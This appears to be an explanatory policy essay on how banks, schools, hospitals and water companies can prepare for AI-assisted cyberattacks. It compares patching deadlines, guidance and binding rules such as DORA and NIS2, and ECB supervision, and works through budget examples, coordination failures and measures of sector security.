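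Defenders also have AI, but Murphy and Stone expect weaker organisations to benefit more slowly. If a software maker uses AI to fix its product, customers get the improvement with the next update. But an AI tool that lists a network's machines or spots intruders has to fit each organisation's mix of old systems, and somebody has to install it and pay to run it.

A British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor login, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The survey covers businesses, so it is only a rough guide to schools, hospitals or water companies.

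They also describe two attacks from 2017. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, struck two months after Microsoft released the patch. It infected hundreds of thousands of computers, caused more than $4 billion in damage and severely disrupted Britain's National Health Service. The credit agency Equifax patched most of its systems within days of a warning in March but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax didn't notice until the end of July. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory, but Equifax had done neither in time.

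Neither case fits the argument perfectly. WannaCry spread by itself, so it shows the harm that slow patching can do, but not that a shortage of skilled attackers protects anyone. Equifax had a security executive, IT staff and regular audits, so its problem was poor organisation more than a lack of money. The PaperCut campaign, a year after the paper, is better evidence because it reached many schools that a human crew would probably have ignored. The prediction about identifying attackers has less support so far, since the PaperCut attacker left working files exposed.

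Murphy and Stone recommend that these organisations invest before attacks increase, and that governments encourage them to modernise. Waiting could be expensive because after a wave of attacks everybody would be trying to hire the same few specialists. Modernisation also takes years, and Equifax was still missing important parts of its plan after two. Much of the harm falls on people outside the organisation, such as customers whose data is stolen, so an organisation that considers only its own losses will spend too little. This is the best argument for a sector body to share the cost or a regulator to require the spending.

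### The same deadline in different sectors

A three-day patching deadline works well for a bank with staff on duty every day, but a school whose technician works only on Mondays and Tuesdays will miss the deadline for any patch released on a Wednesday or Thursday. PHP released its patch on a Wednesday, and PaperCut released its first patch on a Thursday. The Monday after PaperCut's release was a public holiday in England, so the technician would have returned on Tuesday 1 September, the morning of the mass attack.

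Banks can also move staff when priorities change. EconoTimes reports that HSBC has put non-mandatory system changes on hold to concentrate on security. A school with one technician has nobody to reassign, and that person still has to do routine work such as fixing projectors. ENISA expects large organisations to adopt fast patching sooner, because smaller ones lack resources, skills and attention to security.

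Fines also affect public bodies differently from private companies. A fine reduces a bank's profits, and its owners can demand better security. A fine on a state school or public hospital takes money from pupils or patients, and may leave even less for IT. Schools and hospitals also depend on budgets that somebody else sets, often a year ahead, so if a rule announced in July took effect in October, they would have to comply without any money budgeted for it.

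| Sector | Main obstacle to a three-day deadline | A rule that might work better |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Many connected systems and outside suppliers | The deadline itself, with inspections and penalties |
| Schools | Few technicians, who may work part time | A deadline for the company that manages their computers, and a funded emergency service |
| Hospitals | Equipment that needs its maker's approval to change | Three days to isolate the equipment, and longer to patch it |
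| Small water companies | Small security budgets, and controls that must keep running | Three days to disconnect remote access, with a shared engineer to help |

For schools, the rule puts the duty on a company that can meet it. A company that manages 50 schools can afford to keep someone on call, and a regulator would have to inspect one company instead of 50 schools. But the company will raise its prices, so the sector body also has to fund the schools.

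### Voluntary guidance and binding rules

Guidance is quicker to produce than legislation because it is not binding. ENISA began drafting its note on the strongest AI models on 4 May 2026 and published it in July, after several rounds of comments from national authorities. The EU adopted DORA and the NIS2 directive on the same day in December 2022. DORA took effect in January 2025. NIS2, which covers critical sectors such as health and water, also required each member state to write it into national law.

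Binding rules make it harder to ignore a known weakness. Ropes & Gray explains that under NIS2, management must approve and oversee security measures, and organisations that don't comply can face heavy fines. Organisations must also give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. DORA specifies what banks' contracts with IT suppliers must contain, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*. This helps when a supplier would refuse the same terms if a single bank asked for them.

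| Instrument | Speed | Consequence of ignoring it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the Five Eyes agencies, ENISA and CERT-EU | Weeks or months | None directly | Time to read it and choose what applies |
| ECB letter | Three months after the launch of Mythos Preview, plus almost four months for banks to reply | Closer supervision, backed by DORA | Specialists' time and the repairs themselves |
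| DORA | Two years from adoption to taking effect | Orders and penalties from supervisors | Tests, records and new supplier contracts |
| NIS2 | At least as slow, because each country had to pass its own law | Fines, and responsibility for managers | Security measures and incident reports |

Guidance can later affect how an organisation's security is judged. Ropes & Gray expects British authorities to increasingly judge security by what was technically possible and commercially available at the time of an incident. In June, the Five Eyes agencies issued a statement warning that AI may transform attack and defence within months, and urging leaders to give their security staff authority and money. A hospital that ignored the statement could find it harder to argue that its measures were reasonable. For most small members, though, a possible court case is a weaker incentive than an inspection.

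The ECB's approach has much of the speed of guidance and the force of law, because a broad law was already in place and the supervisor could adapt its demands by letter. British financial authorities moved even faster. They set out practical steps for firms in May, according to a Bank of England speech. Other sectors with a suitable law could copy the ECB's method, but they probably could not discuss a plan with every organisation, as supervisors can with about 110 banks. An education ministry with 20,000 schools, for example, would have to check the suppliers and a random sample of schools.

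### A budget example

A sector body also has to divide its money between general security and measures aimed at AI attackers. In an invented example, a sector has 500 members, each with a 10% chance of being compromised in a given year, so it can expect 50 compromises. Help with general security costs $15,000 per member, or $7.5 million, and halves the risk. A shared service that detects AI attackers costs $2 million and stops a fifth of the compromises that would otherwise happen.

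| Purchase | Compromises expected without it | Compromises avoided | Cost per compromise avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline help | 50 | 25 | $300,000 |
| Shared detection alone | 50 | 10 | $200,000 |
| Shared detection after baseline help | 25 | 5 | $400,000 |
| Baseline help that cuts risk by only a fifth | 50 | 10 | $750,000 |

Shared detection alone leaves 40 compromises a year, although it looks like the better buy at first. Baseline help alone leaves 25, and the two together leave 20. Detection costs twice as much per compromise avoided once the baseline is in place, because fewer attacks are left to stop. If a seller quotes only $200,000 per compromise avoided, that figure is right only for a sector that has done nothing else.

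The best purchase depends on how much harm a compromise does. If the average compromise costs $300,000, including harm to outsiders, the sector should buy detection alone. Above $400,000, it should buy both detection and the baseline help. The choice also depends heavily on how well the baseline help works, and the evidence on that is poor. If the help cuts risk by only a fifth, its cost per compromise avoided rises from $300,000 to $750,000. It would also prevent 15 fewer compromises a year, so a randomised trial of it would be worth paying for.

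The two measures may also affect each other. If better basic security slowed attackers enough for detection to stop a third of the remaining 25 compromises, each compromise avoided would cost $240,000. But if both measures mostly stop the same careless attackers, detection might stop only a tenth of the 25, at $800,000 each.

The best use of the money also depends on how risk is distributed among members, which an average doesn't show. Suppose that 100 weak members each have a 30% chance of compromise in a year and the other 400 each have a 5% chance, which still makes 50 compromises a year. Giving baseline help to only the weak members would cost $1.5 million and avoid 15 compromises, at $100,000 each. Adding shared detection would avoid seven more, at about $286,000 each. Together, the two measures would avoid 22 compromises for $3.5 million. Giving baseline help to every member without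 shared detection would avoid 25 for $7.5 million. If the sector took the $3.5 million option and then extended baseline help to the other 400 members, each further compromise avoided would cost $750,000.

With these inputs, the sector should help its weakest members with the basics first, then buy shared detection, and only then improve the basics at members that are already fairly secure. A fixed split, such as 80% for general measures and 20% for AI-specific ones, would not account for how the value of each purchase depends on what the sector already has. A sector of banks that have done the basics could reasonably spend a much larger share on AI-specific measures than a sector of schools.

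### How coordination fails

Warnings often arrive late because too many organisations handle them in turn. If a national agency takes six hours to approve a warning, a sector body takes another six and a school office forwards it the next morning, attackers who wrote an exploit in four hours have had about a day to use it. Even a prompt warning is useless if nobody at the school is allowed to act on it. ENISA calls this the "Authority Gap" and blames the committees that have to approve changes. Ropes & Gray recommends naming one person who can override the normal process in an emergency. A head teacher could give the technician permission in advance to disconnect any system on an agreed list.

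Duplicated reporting takes up victims' time when they have the least to spare. An organisation may have to report a single incident to its regulator, the national response team and the data protection authority, each with its own form and deadline. According to Ropes & Gray, a planned US rule would add deadlines of 72 hours for reporting incidents at critical infrastructure and 24 hours for reporting ransom payments.

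Authorities can receive more of these reports than they can handle. If all 395 PaperCut victims were in one country and each filed three reports, the authorities there would have to read 1,185. At half an hour each, that is almost 600 hours of work, or a week for 15 people. ENISA warns that simultaneous incidents could exceed what national teams can handle, and asks how they should set priorities when every incident meets the legal threshold. A shared form would help, but authorities first have to agree on what its terms mean. In her December speech, Buch pointed to the need for common definitions, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*.

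Fear of liability makes victims slow to share what they know. A hospital that reports an intrusion in the first hour may get some details wrong, and a patient's lawyer could later quote those mistakes. The hospital's lawyers may therefore prefer to wait for a full investigation, but by then the warning is of little use to others. A sector body can lower the risk by removing the victim's name and passing on only what others need, such as the affected product and the attacker's network addresses. It should also keep this reporting channel separate from the regulator's investigators. Lawmakers could go further and bar the use of early warnings as evidence of negligence, as long as the organisation remains accountable for the weakness itself.

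Sharing services saves money, which makes the danger of depending on one supplier easier to overlook. Suppose one company monitors all 400 schools and has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes every customer. Splitting the schools equally among four companies with the same risk keeps the average at four exposed schools a year. A breach somewhere becomes about four times as likely, but each one affects only 100 schools. If the companies' breaches are independent, a year in which all 400 schools are exposed becomes extremely unlikely. The split is worth some extra cost if the sector could help 100 schools at once but not 400.

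Four companies that use the same software or AI model don't give this protection. EconoTimes reports that outside providers were involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks, and that a few companies dominate the market. Euro-area banks also had no access to some of the strongest AI models in July, according to TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026). The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, warned the same month that relying on AI companies outside the EU creates "strategic dependency and geopolitical risks".

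### Signs that a sector is improving

The most obvious measure, the number of reported incidents, can rise while security improves. If compromises fall from 50 to 40 a year while the share that members detect and report rises from 30% to 60%, reports rise from 15 to 24. A sector body that punished members for this increase would soon receive fewer reports and know less about the compromises that occur.

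Chance also affects the count. In the sector of 500 members, the yearly number of compromises would typically vary by about seven either way even if nothing changed. A fall from 50 to 40 could be luck, though a fall to 25 almost certainly would not be. The sector body therefore needs other indicators that change sooner.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members that act on an urgent warning within four hours | Ask for a reply, then check some of the answers with an outside scan | People may reply before they have done anything |
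| Total hours that vulnerable systems stay reachable after the first exploit | Scan members' internet addresses every few hours | Scans miss systems inside the network |
| Share of members whose main suppliers the sector body knows | Compare a yearly survey with a sample of invoices | Members forget old contracts |
| Time to restore an important system | Name a system without warning at a random sample of members | The system chosen may be unusually easy |
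| Share of the weakest quarter of members that meet the baseline | Send an independent assessor | Members may leave bad systems out of the assessment |
| Cost per compromise avoided | Compare members that got help first with those still waiting | Small groups give uncertain results |

The sector body should set targets that suit whoever has to meet them. ENISA wants defenders to detect and respond to attacks in under ten minutes. A shared monitoring service could aim for that, but a school can't while its technician is at home. A useful first target for the school might be to have someone who answers the phone on a Saturday and can disconnect the print server within an hour.

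Results for the weakest members deserve more attention than the average. If 360 of the 400 schools cut their response time from two days to one hour and the other 40 still take two weeks, the average falls from about 77 hours to 35, but those 40 schools are as exposed as before.
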